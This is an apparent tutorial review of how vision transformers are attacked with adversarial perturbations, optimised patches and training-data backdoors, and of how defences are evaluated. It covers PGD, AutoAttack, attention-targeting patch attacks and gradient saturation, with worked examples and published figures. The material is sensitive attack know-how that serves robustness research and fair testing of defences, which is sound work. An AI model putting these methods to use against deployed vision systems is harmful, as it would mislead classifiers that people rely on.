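# Measuring the robustness of vision transformers to adversarial and backdoor attacks, and comparing defences fairly

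## Vision transformers, the two kinds of attack, and the basic measures

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its standard form and showed that, after training on enough pictures, it could match or beat the convolutional neural networks (CNNs) that had dominated image recognition until then. An attacker can deliberately cause both types of network to make mistakes. One way is to change a picture too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the model's answer. Another is to slip altered pictures into the training data, so that the finished model misbehaves whenever a certain pattern appears. Researchers measure how well a model withstands such attacks and how much a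 defence helps, but many published figures have turned out to be too high.

### One image inside a ViT

An image of height H and width W contains N = HW/P² square patches of side P. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their models on images of 224 × 224 pixels, which 16-pixel patches divide into 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers. The model multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length, the patch's token. It adds a learned position embedding to each token. This vector differs from place to place in the grid, and without it the later layers would treat the patches as an unordered set. The model also puts an extra token, [CLS] (for "class"), at the start of the sequence. This token does not represent a patch, and it brings the total to 197.

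The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in ViT-Base, which has 86 million parameters. In each layer, self-attention first moves information between tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately. After the last layer, a classifier computes a score for each class from the [CLS] vector alone, so the 196 patches can affect the scores only through the information that attention carries to [CLS].

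The attention formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who devised it for machine translation:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The layer multiplies each token by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V stack these vectors, one row per token, and d is the length of a query or key. The product QKᵀ is a 197 × 197 table with one number for each pairing of a query with a key, and a larger number means a better match. Softmax turns each row of the table into positive weights that add up to one. Multiplying by V then gives each token a weighted average of all the values. If the query of a patch on a dog's ear matches the key of a patch on its muzzle, most of the weight in the ear's row falls on the muzzle, so the muzzle's value contributes most to the ear's average.

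Dividing by √d keeps the gradients usable, which matters as much for gradient-based attacks as for training. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean zero and variance one, their dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products push the softmax into a region where its gradient almost vanishes. Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. ViT-Base has twelve per layer, each with d = 64.

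A CNN's layers slide small filters, often 3 × 3 pixels, across the image, so each output depends on a small neighbourhood, and two distant corners can influence the same output only after many layers. A ViT can combine information from the whole image in one layer, so a change to a single patch can affect every token after that layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that in trained models, some heads in the lowest layers attend to most of the image, while others stay local. This could plausibly make a ViT either easier or harder to attack, so experiments are needed to find out which.

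Because a ViT lacks a CNN's built-in locality, it must learn spatial relations from data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained only on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, CNNs performed better, but ViTs overtook them with larger collections. ViTs therefore usually have heavier pre-training or stronger data augmentation than the CNNs they are compared with, which makes it harder to compare the two designs fairly. Several variants try to reduce this need for data. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) tested two that appear often in this literature: DeiT, which keeps the ViT design and improves the training through augmentation or a CNN teacher, and Swin, which restricts attention to local windows and lets information cross between them.

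### Two attackers

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a trained model give a wrong output. A backdoor is behaviour planted in the model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger.

| | Adversarial example | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | At test time, on a finished model | Before or during training |
| What the attacker changes | The input image, within a small limit | Usually a share of the training images; sometimes the training code or the weights |
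| Access | From full knowledge of the weights down to bare queries | From full control of the training down to placing pictures where a data collector will find them |
| Aim | A wrong label for this image | The attacker's label for any image with the trigger, and normal behaviour otherwise |

An attacker using adversarial examples usually has to run a new computation for every image, whereas a backdoor attacker does the work during poisoning and may then only need to paste a sticker-like pattern into a picture. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, stress that the backdoor attacker wants both a high success rate on images with the trigger and good performance on clean ones. The good performance on clean images hides the backdoor from a buyer who tests the model only on ordinary pictures.

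Any claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, that a defence without a threat model makes no falsifiable claim. The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular label (a targeted attack). Researchers usually assume a white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients. This assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. It also gives a more informative test, because a model that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands one who knows less, while the reverse does not hold.

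### Budgets in grey levels

The attacker is normally limited in how much they may change the image. The image x is one long list of colour values, and the attacker adds a change δ to it. A norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of δ as a single number, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest size allowed, so ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Most papers use the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one value. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker may alter all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image at once, but none by more than ε.

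Papers scale colour values to run from 0 to 1, whereas an ordinary image file stores them as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A budget of 4/255 therefore lets an attack raise or lower each pixel's red, green and blue values by up to four levels. A budget of 0.001 allows only about a quarter of a level, so saving the attacked image as an ordinary file would remove the attack's changes through rounding.

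*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, set ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32 × 32 pictures. Such budgets are meant to be too small to alter what the picture shows, so the right answer stays the same. RobustBench also ranks models under the ℓ2 norm, ordinary Euclidean length, with a budget of 0.5 for the CIFAR sets. The two kinds of budget cannot be converted into each other, because an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change either a single colour value by 127 levels or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR picture by about 2.3 levels each.

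A robustness figure is almost meaningless without the attack budget, because accuracy depends so heavily on it. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) reports that DeiT-S, a small ViT with ordinary training, classified 76.8% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly. Under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with preset parameters, its accuracy fell to 22.1% at a budget of 0.001 and to zero at 4/255.

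Small-norm budgets are an unrealistic model of real attacks, since a real attacker need not stay within four grey levels. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but still defend the practice, because a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against a less constrained attacker, and because a precise limit makes results comparable. Passing the test is necessary but far from sufficient to show that a model is robust.

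### What gets counted

A model labels 80 of 100 test images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 80%. After a white-box attack on every image with a budget of 4/255, the model still labels 45 correctly. Its robust accuracy for that attack and budget is 45%.

The denominator is all 100 images. The 20 that the model got wrong from the start count as failures because the attacker may leave an image unchanged (δ = 0 is within any budget), so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Dividing by only the 80 originally correct images would give 56% for the same result. The denominator can be ambiguous because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, papers differ on whether an image must start out correctly classified for its altered version to count as an adversarial example.

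The number of test images also affects how precisely accuracy can be measured. Shao and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the whole ImageNet test set but robust accuracy on 1,000 images. With a random sample of 1,000, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so a gap of one or two points between models may be due to chance.

To measure a backdoor attack, suppose the tester adds the trigger to 100 images, none of which belongs to the attacker's target class. If the backdoored model assigns 92 of them to that class, the attack success rate (ASR) is 92%. The tester leaves out images from the target class because a correct answer on them would look like a success for the attacker. The model may still misclassify some of the remaining eight images. If it gives five of them their true labels, the recovered accuracy is 5%. *Backdoor Directions in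 Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) also calls this measure "robust accuracy", although it involves no perturbation budget.

### Training against the attack

The best-known defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images that the training procedure generates as it goes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one problem inside another. With an ℓ∞ budget it reads:

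min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an image and y for its correct label. L is the loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label, and E is the average over images from the data distribution. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the permitted change to each image that raises the loss most. The trainer then solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep the average loss low even under those changes. In practice, each training step attacks a batch of images, commonly with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps within the budget, and then updates the weights using the attacked images.

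(Symbols wander between papers. Bai and colleagues write ε for the perturbation itself in this formula, and Abad and colleagues write ε for the poisoning rate, the share of training images that a backdoor attacker has altered.)

If training drove the bracketed loss close to zero for every image, no permitted attack on those images could succeed. But the maximum in that loss is hard to find, because the loss has many separate peaks as δ varies and a gradient method climbs only one of them, which may not be the highest. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found peaks that lay far apart but had very similar heights. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients would do much better than PGD, though they granted that their search might have missed isolated higher peaks.

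### Why robust accuracy is only an upper bound

Strictly defined, robust accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Croce and colleagues note that calculating it exactly is NP-hard (no efficient method is known) even for single-layer networks. An attack tries only some of the changes, so its failure on an image doesn't prove that the image is robust, because a better attack might succeed. The share of images still classified correctly after an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

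In the example, 45 images survived. If a second attack breaks five of them, the bound falls to 40%. If a third attack breaks only ten of the 100 images, all of them already broken, the bound stays at 40%, because images broken by earlier attacks still count as broken. For a fixed model, image set and budget, a new attack can lower the bound but never raise it. AutoAttack therefore runs its four attacks in turn, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

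Bai and colleagues, for example, adversarially trained a DeiT-S and attacked it with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Its robust accuracy was 43.95% against five steps of PGD, 41.03% against ten and 40.32% against a hundred. AutoAttack, which varies the loss function and includes a gradient-free attack, reduced the same model's accuracy to 35.50%, even though the PGD figure had nearly levelled off. The true value may be lower still.

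Clean accuracy doesn't have this problem because it is an average, and a larger random sample makes it more precise. Random sampling is of little use for measuring the worst case. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. For a backdoor, ASR with one trigger is also an average, but it is only a lower bound on what an attacker might achieve with a better trigger.

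Certified methods prove that no change to a given image within a stated radius alters the prediction, although some variants guarantee this only with high probability. They therefore give a lower bound on robust accuracy. This bound is often far below the model's true robust accuracy, especially when the model was not trained for certification.

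## How gradient attacks work on a vision transformer

Even a 32 × 32 image has too many permitted changes to try them all, so most white-box attackers follow the gradient of the loss. The gradient has one entry for each colour value in the image, showing how fast the loss changes as that value increases. Computing it takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

### One step, then many

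The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2015, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and the sign function turns each of its entries into +1, −1 or 0. FGSM therefore moves every colour value with a nonzero gradient by the full ε, however small that gradient is. Over a short distance the loss is roughly linear, so a change δ raises it by about g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, where the g's are the gradient entries. Under the ℓ∞ budget, each product is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and size ε. If the loss were exactly linear, FGSM would find the worst change in one step.

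The loss of a deep network bends, and a gradient measured at the unaltered image may be out of date before the step is over. PGD takes shorter steps and computes a new gradient after each. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, give the usual form:

x₀ = Proj(x + u), with each entry of u drawn at random between −ε and ε

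xₖ₊₁ = Proj(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(θ, xₖ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Proj moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. Under an ℓ∞ budget, Proj clips each colour value to within ε of its original. Implementations also clip values to the range from 0 to 1 so that the result is still a valid image.

Take an image with only two pixels. Let u and v be the changes to them in grey levels, neither larger than 4 in size, and suppose the loss rises by 3u + v − uv above its value on the unaltered image. The gradient is then (3 − v, 1 − u). At the unaltered image it is (3, 1), so FGSM moves to (4, 4), where the rise in loss is 12 + 4 − 16 = 0. FGSM has spent the whole budget and gained nothing. PGD with a step of 2 and a random start at (2, 1) does better:

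| Step | Gradient | Before projection | After projection | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | (2, 1) | 5 |
| 1 | (2, −1) | (4, −1) | (4, −1) | 15 |
| 2 | (4, −3) | (6, −3) | (4, −3) | 21 |
| 3 | (6, −3) | (6, −5) | (4, −4) | 24 |

No permitted change raises the loss by more than 24. PGD would also have reached this maximum from the unaltered image, in four steps, so it succeeded here because it recomputed the gradient at each step. A bad starting point can still make the attack fail. At (−2, 4) the gradient is (−1, 3), so PGD moves to the corner (−4, 4), where the rise is 8, and stays there. If the model makes a mistake only when the rise exceeds 20, a tester who ran PGD once from that start would wrongly call the image robust. Testers therefore often repeat PGD from several random starts and count an image as broken if any run succeeds.

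### When the loss gives no direction

PGD can also fail for purely numerical reasons. The network outputs a score for each class, called a logit and written z, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities p. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Its gradient is a sum over the wrong classes i:

∇ₓL = Σ pᵢ ∇ₓ(zᵢ − z_y)

Each wrong class contributes to the gradient in proportion to its probability. If the correct logit leads the next one by 20, the runner-up has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so small entries weaken the attack only through numerical error. Yu and colleagues identify underflow, in which a number too small for its format becomes zero, and rounding, whose errors can exceed a very small entry. If every entry becomes zero, PGD stops changing the image, and the image looks robust.

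One remedy is Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, which avoids exponentials. It is the highest wrong logit minus the correct logit, and it stays usable however confident the model is. Yu and colleagues object that it ignores the other logits. They keep cross-entropy but first divide all logits by the gap between the top two, treating that gap as a constant when they differentiate. An earlier version set the rescaled gap to 1 based on experiments, while the 2025 version derives the best value from an analysis of the errors. In their tests on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the rescaled loss gave stronger attacks than the older losses.

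### The four parts of AutoAttack

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein put AutoAttack together in 2020 so that a poor choice of loss or step size would be less likely to pass for robustness. Jain and Dutta (2024), in the supplement to *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, describe its parts, which fail in different circumstances:

| Part | How it searches | Failure it helps to cover |
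|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | PGD that adjusts its own step size | A step size that suits one model and not another |
| Targeted APGD with the logit-ratio loss | Heads for one chosen wrong class at a time | Cross-entropy gradients that vanish on confident models; runs that head for an unpromising class |
| Targeted FAB (fast adaptive boundary attack) | Looks for the smallest change that makes the model give a chosen wrong class | Images on which climbing the loss within a fixed budget goes astray |
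| Square | Adds randomly coloured squares and keeps those that raise the loss | Gradients that mislead or are missing |

The logit-ratio loss, whose full name is difference of logits ratio (DLR), is in its untargeted form

−(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Suppose the logits are 6, 4 and 1 and the first class is correct. The loss is −2/5 = −0.4. If a defender multiplies the last layer by ten, the logits become 60, 40 and 10, and the loss is still −0.4. The wrong classes, which together had about 12% of the probability, now have about two billionths, and cross-entropy gives correspondingly tiny gradients. The targeted form puts the logit of the chosen class in place of the highest wrong one and uses a slightly different denominator. Both targeted parts repeat their search for several classes, which makes them expensive,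 and Jain and Dutta name FAB as the slowest of the four.

Standard AutoAttack is designed for networks that always give the same image the same scores. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) tested a non-transformer network whose internal state starts at random. They therefore used AutoAttack's randomised version, averaging over 20 random draws to estimate gradients. They ran the Square attack separately because it doesn't need backpropagated gradients.

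All four parts treat the network as a single function from pixels to class scores. Their losses have no term for attention, although much of what an attacker could exploit in a ViT happens there.

### Two paths through self-attention

A patch influences the other tokens through its value and through the attention weight its key receives. An attacker who changes the patch's pixels changes both. For one attention head, the output is A(X)XW_V, where X holds the tokens, A(X) holds the attention weights, and W_V is the learned matrix that produces the values. By the product rule, the gradient has one term for the change in the values and one for the change in the weights, each with the other held fixed.

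With only two tokens the arithmetic is short. Let g be the gap between their attention logits, the numbers that enter the softmax. The first token gets the weight a = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), and the output is

o = a·v₁ + (1 − a)·v₂

The derivative of o with respect to v₁ is a, and the derivative with respect to the gap is a(1 − a)(v₁ − v₂). At a gap of 0, both tokens get half the weight and a(1 − a) is 0.25. This factor falls to about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ at a gap of 10 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at a gap of 20. The standard 16-bit format rounds 2 × 10⁻⁹ to zero because it cannot hold a positive number much below 6 × 10⁻⁸. The bfloat16 format, also 16 bits, has a far wider range and would keep it. As the gap grows from 0 to 20, the derivative with respect to v₁ rises from 0.5 to almost 1. The softmax is then called saturated, and hardly any gradient passes back through it.

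The small derivative greatly understates how much the weights can change. At a gap of 10, a linear estimate from the derivative is that lowering the gap by 20 would reduce the first token's weight by about 0.0009. In fact the weight would fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and the output would switch from one token's content to the other's. The estimate fails because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and a saturated softmax barely responds to those, even though a large enough change in the gap alters the weights sharply.

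*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) measured this imbalance in three trained ViTs and two trained DeiTs. In the first six layers, the median ratio of the attention-weight term to the value term was between 0.027 and 0.066, so the weight term was typically about 20 times smaller. The medians come from a single photograph, but they vary little between models. PGD adds the two terms before it takes the sign, so the larger term nearly always determines the sign. For example, if the value term is +1 for a pixel and the weight term is −0.05, PGD increases the pixel's value. PGD therefore optimises the content of the patches almost as if the attention weights were constants.

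An earlier study, *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021), tested self-attention with BPDA to rule out gradient masking, where gradients no longer guide an attack. BPDA is an attack that replaces an operation lacking a useful derivative with a smooth substitute on the backward pass. Softmax has a derivative everywhere, so this check might not reveal a derivative that is too small to affect the gradient's sign.

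### Underflow inside the attention blocks

Jain and Dutta argue that, in addition to this shrinkage, the attention softmax underflows in the same way as the output softmax. ViT-Base has 144 attention heads, each with its own softmax. For a normally trained ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches, Jain and Dutta plotted the gap between the largest and second-largest attention logits. The gap reaches about 40 in the first block, about 200 in the sixth and about 1,000 in the twelfth. Even in 32-bit arithmetic, the exponential rounds to zero once the gap is a little over 100.

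Their correction multiplies the attention logits by a factor λ:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(λQKᵀ/√d) V

A λ below 1 narrows every gap and moves the softmax out of its flat region. On a ViT adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, setting λ to 0.01 in every block lowered accuracy under 100-step PGD with a budget of 8/255 from 61.10% to 59.43%. Setting λ to 10 raised accuracy under the same attack to 66.78% but lowered clean accuracy by nearly two points. A defender who sharpened the attention could report more than five points of extra robustness against PGD, and smaller gradients might account for much of that gain.

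The best λ may differ between blocks, so Jain and Dutta also search for a separate factor for each block, which they call Adaptive Attention Scaling (AAS). AAS takes ten gradient steps on the factors alone, keeping them between 10⁻⁷ and 1, to make the features after each block differ as much as possible from those of the unscaled model. They then run an ordinary attack on the rescaled model. With AAS, accuracy under 100-step PGD fell from 61.10% to 58.01% on CIFAR-10, from 30.01% to 27.02% on CIFAR-100, and from 29.75% to 26.12% on ImageNet-100, a subset of 100 ImageNet classes. PGD without AAS did not lower accuracy as much, even with 1,000 steps.

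AAS also strengthens attacks that use no softmax at the output. The Carlini–Wagner loss reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 59.98% without AAS and 57.73% with it, and the logit-ratio loss gave almost the same results. Underflow at the output cannot explain this difference of about two percentage points. Accuracy also fell steadily as Jain and Dutta applied the factors to more blocks, which fits their explanation.

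But rescaling the attention also changes the model, which weakens the test. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls slightly, from 87.43% to 87.31%, and according to the supplement, the attacker receives the rescaled model with its factors fixed. The lower figures therefore belong to a slightly different network, which may be less robust. A cleaner test would compute the attack on the rescaled model and then feed the resulting images to the original. Jain and Dutta also took their histograms from a normally trained model, whereas the accuracies come from adversarially trained ones. With λ at 0.0001 throughout, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 86.23%, which is odd because a logit gap of 1,000 shrinks to 0.1 and the attention weights should be nearly equal. Either this model makes little use of selective attention or its logits are very large.

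AutoAttack offers a comparison that does not depend on rescaling. On a ViT with standard adversarial training, accuracy was 59.12% under 100-step PGD, 54.24% when Jain and Dutta added AAS, and 53.14% under AutoAttack. They describe the difference between PGD with AAS and AutoAttack as less than one point in all cases, though their results include differences of up to about 1.5 points. PGD alone was plainly too weak, since it left accuracy six points higher than AutoAttack did. AutoAttack needed no special treatment of attention to reach its result, so a tester who already runs it has less need of AAS for small changes to the whole image. AAS takes much less time, adding about 5% to the attack time by Jain and Dutta's estimate.

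They also rescaled the attention at intervals during adversarial training to stop the logits from growing. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.14% to 56.61%, and adding AAS to PGD now lowered accuracy by only 0.34 points. This small drop is what one would expect if large attention logits had been weakening PGD.

### A few patches instead of the whole image

Small changes to every pixel are not well suited to exploiting attention, because they spread the perturbation budget over all 196 image patches. In an adversarial patch attack, the attacker can instead set the pixels in one small region to any colour but cannot change the rest. The adversarial patch looks like a common kind of backdoor trigger, but it works on an unpoisoned model.

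Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared patches that an attacker had optimised with patches that had merely suffered noise, blur and similar damage. They paired DeiT-small with ResNet50 and DeiT-tiny with ResNet18, ResNet being a standard family of CNNs, and trained both members of each pair with the same recipe. For natural damage they applied 15 kinds of corruption at the highest severity to randomly chosen patches. For the attack they ran 10,000 PGD steps on patches aligned with DeiT's own grid. They report fooling rates, the percentage of images misclassified afterwards among those that both models had classified correctly:

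| Altered patches (of 196) | ResNet50 | DeiT-small | ResNet18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 corrupted | 3.7 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| 96 corrupted | 18.2 | 7.4 | 31.6 | 14.6 |
| 160 corrupted | 43.4 | 22.1 | 56.4 | 35.8 |
| 196 corrupted | 49.8 | 38.9 | 61.3 | 55.9 |
| 1 adversarial | 30.6 | 61.5 | 39.4 | 63.3 |
| 2 adversarial | 59.3 | 95.4 | 73.8 | 95.8 |
| 4 adversarial | 87.2 | 100 | 96.1 | 100 |

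DeiT-small makes less than half as many new mistakes as ResNet50 when half the image is ruined, but twice as many when a single optimised patch covers about 0.5% of the image.

The exponential in the softmax explains both results. Suppose a query matches all 197 tokens equally well, so each gets about 0.5% of the attention. If damage lowers one patch's attention logit by 10, that patch's weight falls to about two ten-millionths, and the other tokens' weights rise slightly to compensate. A CNN cannot reduce a damaged patch's weight this way because its filters treat every location alike. If an attacker instead raises the logit by 10, the patch takes 99% of the weight, and the query's token receives almost only the attacker's content. Random damage is unlikely to produce a key that matches the queries, but an optimiser can search for one.

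Gu and colleagues' attention maps are consistent with this account. DeiT gave less weight to corrupted patches that covered the main object, and more weight to adversarial ones. When Gu and colleagues took the gradient for the correct class, the pixel with the largest gradient in the image lay inside the adversarial patch 8.3% of the time for DeiT-small and 0.17% for ResNet50. The patch's position made little difference to DeiT, but patches near the centre did the most damage to the ResNets.

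Gu and colleagues propose a defence that uses a temperature in the attention softmax to stop any single patch from dominating. This is mathematically the same as setting Jain and Dutta's λ below 1. It also gives the attacker better gradients, so saturation is less likely to mislead a test of this kind of defence than a test of one that sharpens attention.

### Aiming at the attention logits

Gu and colleagues optimised their patches only through cross-entropy, and the patches drew attention as a side effect. Lovisotto and colleagues optimised for attention directly. They first used artificial tokens drawn from a normal distribution to work out when a single token can capture the attention of the rest. A smaller change was enough when the query and key matrices had larger weights, when the tokens had more dimensions, and when the tokens' average lay further from zero. When the average is far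 from zero, the queries and keys form two separate clusters, so moving one key towards the queries makes it the best match for all of them.

Trained models seem to meet these conditions. The largest singular value of the combined query-key matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector, was about 0.8 in the first layer of a ViT-Base with random weights. After training, it was 61 in ViT-Base and 175 in DeiT-Base.

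Their attack, Attention-Fool, adds a term to the loss. If B is the table of attention logits, QKᵀ/√d, and i* is the token under the adversarial patch, the term for one head is the average logit that the n queries give to that token:

L = (1/n) Σⱼ Bⱼᵢ*

B is computed before the softmax, so saturation in that head cannot shrink this term's gradient. Lovisotto and colleagues first normalise the queries and keys to make the heads comparable. They then combine the terms from all heads and layers with a smooth maximum, which favours redirecting a few heads completely over shifting all of them slightly. A variant counts only the query of the [CLS] token, whose output the classifier uses to make its prediction.

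The test used 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a 16 × 16 pixel patch in the top left corner, and 250 PGD steps. Some runs added momentum, which averages the gradient over successive steps. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The attention term is the [CLS] variant, and "384" marks models that take 384 × 384 images, where the patch covers only 0.17% of the image.

| Model | No attack | PGD | PGD + attention term | PGD with momentum | Momentum + attention term |
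|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 73.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-Base | 85.0 | 13.5 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-Base-384 | 86.4 | 31.2 | 13.0 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 69.4 | 19.8 | 11.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-Base | 82.0 | 36.0 | 33.7 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-Base-384 | 82.0 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 41.7 | 40.6 |

The attention term takes ViT-Base from a weak result to total failure. For the larger DeiTs it adds little, and most of the attack's improvement comes from momentum, which is not specific to attention. When combined with momentum, the version that counts all queries even made the attack on DeiT-Base slightly weaker, at 19.3% against 16.8%. So a large part of the apparent robustness under plain PGD came from poor optimisation in general, and the share due to neglected attention weights varies greatly between models.

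A ResNet50 kept 49.0% accuracy under PGD with momentum, but Lovisotto and colleagues note that a patch in the centre could lower a CNN's accuracy more. In their tests, Patch-RS, which uses random search instead of gradients, left ViT-Base at 49.8% accuracy, while their own attack reduced it to 0.1%. Square also relies on random search, so it may be a poor backup check when the weakness lies in the attention weights and the attacker controls only a small patch.

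The strongest evidence that attention itself is the weak point comes from DETR, an object detector that feeds the output of a CNN into a transformer. On 100 images, one version had a mean average precision (the standard detection measure) of 54.4. A 64 × 64 patch optimised with the ordinary loss reduced this to 31.8, and adding the attention term for the first transformer layer reduced it to 2.1. The score was also 2.1 when Lovisotto and colleagues optimised the attention term alone, without using the detector's predictions. The other three versions of DETR were harder to break this way.

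Fu, Zhang and colleagues published a related attack, Patch-Fool, in 2022. It chooses the patch that receives the most attention in the unaltered image, then optimises its pixels to attract more. Its attention term uses the weights after the softmax, so its gradient shrinks along with the derivative a(1 − a). Lovisotto and colleagues re-ran this loss with their own optimiser and a fixed corner patch, in place of Patch-Fool's optimiser and choice of location. ViT-Base kept 17.5% accuracy and DeiT-Base 52.9%, and on all six models the loss lowered accuracy less than ordinary cross-entropy with momentum. Because of these changes, the results compare loss functions and are only weak evidence of the complete attack's strength.

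An attacker can also use attention maps to choose which parts of an image to change. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) does this for models that turn camera images and instructions into actions. One variant multiplies the image gradient by the attention map, and another keeps the gradient only in the patches with the highest attention scores. Both concentrate the changes on patches that the model already relies on, and could be combined with a loss that redirects attention.

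In a transfer attack, an attacker without access to the target's weights computes the altered image on a substitute model and hopes that it also fools the target. This attacker has reason to weaken or skip the attention gradients instead, because attention patterns peculiar to the substitute can misdirect the attack. Lovisotto and colleagues cite one transfer attack that skips the attention gradients altogether. In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer*, Ming, Ren and colleagues (2024) describe others that set the largest token gradients in each layer to zero, which they consider too aggressive because it ignores how the layers interact. *TESSER* (2025) keeps the gradients but reweights them in the attention and other modules according to the importance of each token. Results from transfer and white-box attacks on the same ViT can therefore come from opposite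 treatments of the same gradient.

### Attention by subtraction

Some newer transformers change the attention formula itself. Differential attention, which Ye and colleagues introduced in 2025, computes two tables of attention weights, A₁ and A₂, and subtracts one from the other:

Output = (A₁ − λA₂)V

Here λ is a learned number that usually starts at 0.8 and is unrelated to Jain and Dutta's scaling factor. The subtraction cancels attention that both tables give to irrelevant tokens. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* that it can amplify an attacker's small changes rather than cancel them.

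Their argument rests on the angle θ between the gradients of the two tables:

‖∇(A₁ − λA₂)‖² = ‖∇A₁‖² + λ²‖∇A₂‖² − 2λ‖∇A₁‖‖∇A₂‖ cos θ

Suppose both gradients have length 1 and λ is 0.8. The combined gradient has length 0.2 if they point the same way and 1.8 if they point in opposite directions. Takahashi and colleagues argue that training favours opposed gradients, because the subtraction sharpens attention only when one table increases where the other decreases. They found mostly opposed gradients in single-layer models, and in a larger pretrained model the opposition was strongest in the first layer.

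Takahashi and colleagues then attacked small ViTs with and without differential attention and measured how often the attack changed the prediction. Single-layer models were consistently easier to fool with differential attention than without it. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 1/255, the attack changed 41% of predictions when λ started at 0.5, 85% at the default of 0.8, and 42% at 0.95. The researchers attributed the drop at 0.95 to excessive cancellation.

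When Takahashi and colleagues added layers, PGD and AutoAttack succeeded less often with very small changes of 1/255, and models with differential attention went from less robust than ordinary ViTs to more robust. At 4/255, the attacks fooled both kinds of model most of the time. Takahashi and colleagues explain the reversal by comparing two upper bounds on how far a change can grow over D layers, (ᾱL_DA)ᴰ for differential attention and L_baseᴰ for ordinary attention. L_DA and L_base are the average sensitivities per layer, and ᾱ, a number below 1, represents cancellation. If these averages don't change with depth, whichever bound is smaller at one layer is smaller at every depth, so the case for the reversal rests on the experiments.

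Those experiments used small models without adversarial training. Takahashi and colleagues also compared pretrained versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, with and without differential attention. On COCO photographs, the version with differential attention was more vulnerable to both small changes and patches. On ImageNet, it was only slightly more vulnerable to small changes, and the two versions were almost equally vulnerable to patches.

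## Adversarial training of vision transformers

Adversarial training is not specific to one architecture, but replacing the clean images in a published ViT recipe with attacked ones often produces a poor model and sometimes one that learns nothing. Even among successful runs, AutoAttack scores for the same ViT-Base on ImageNet range from 29% to 54%, depending on the training.

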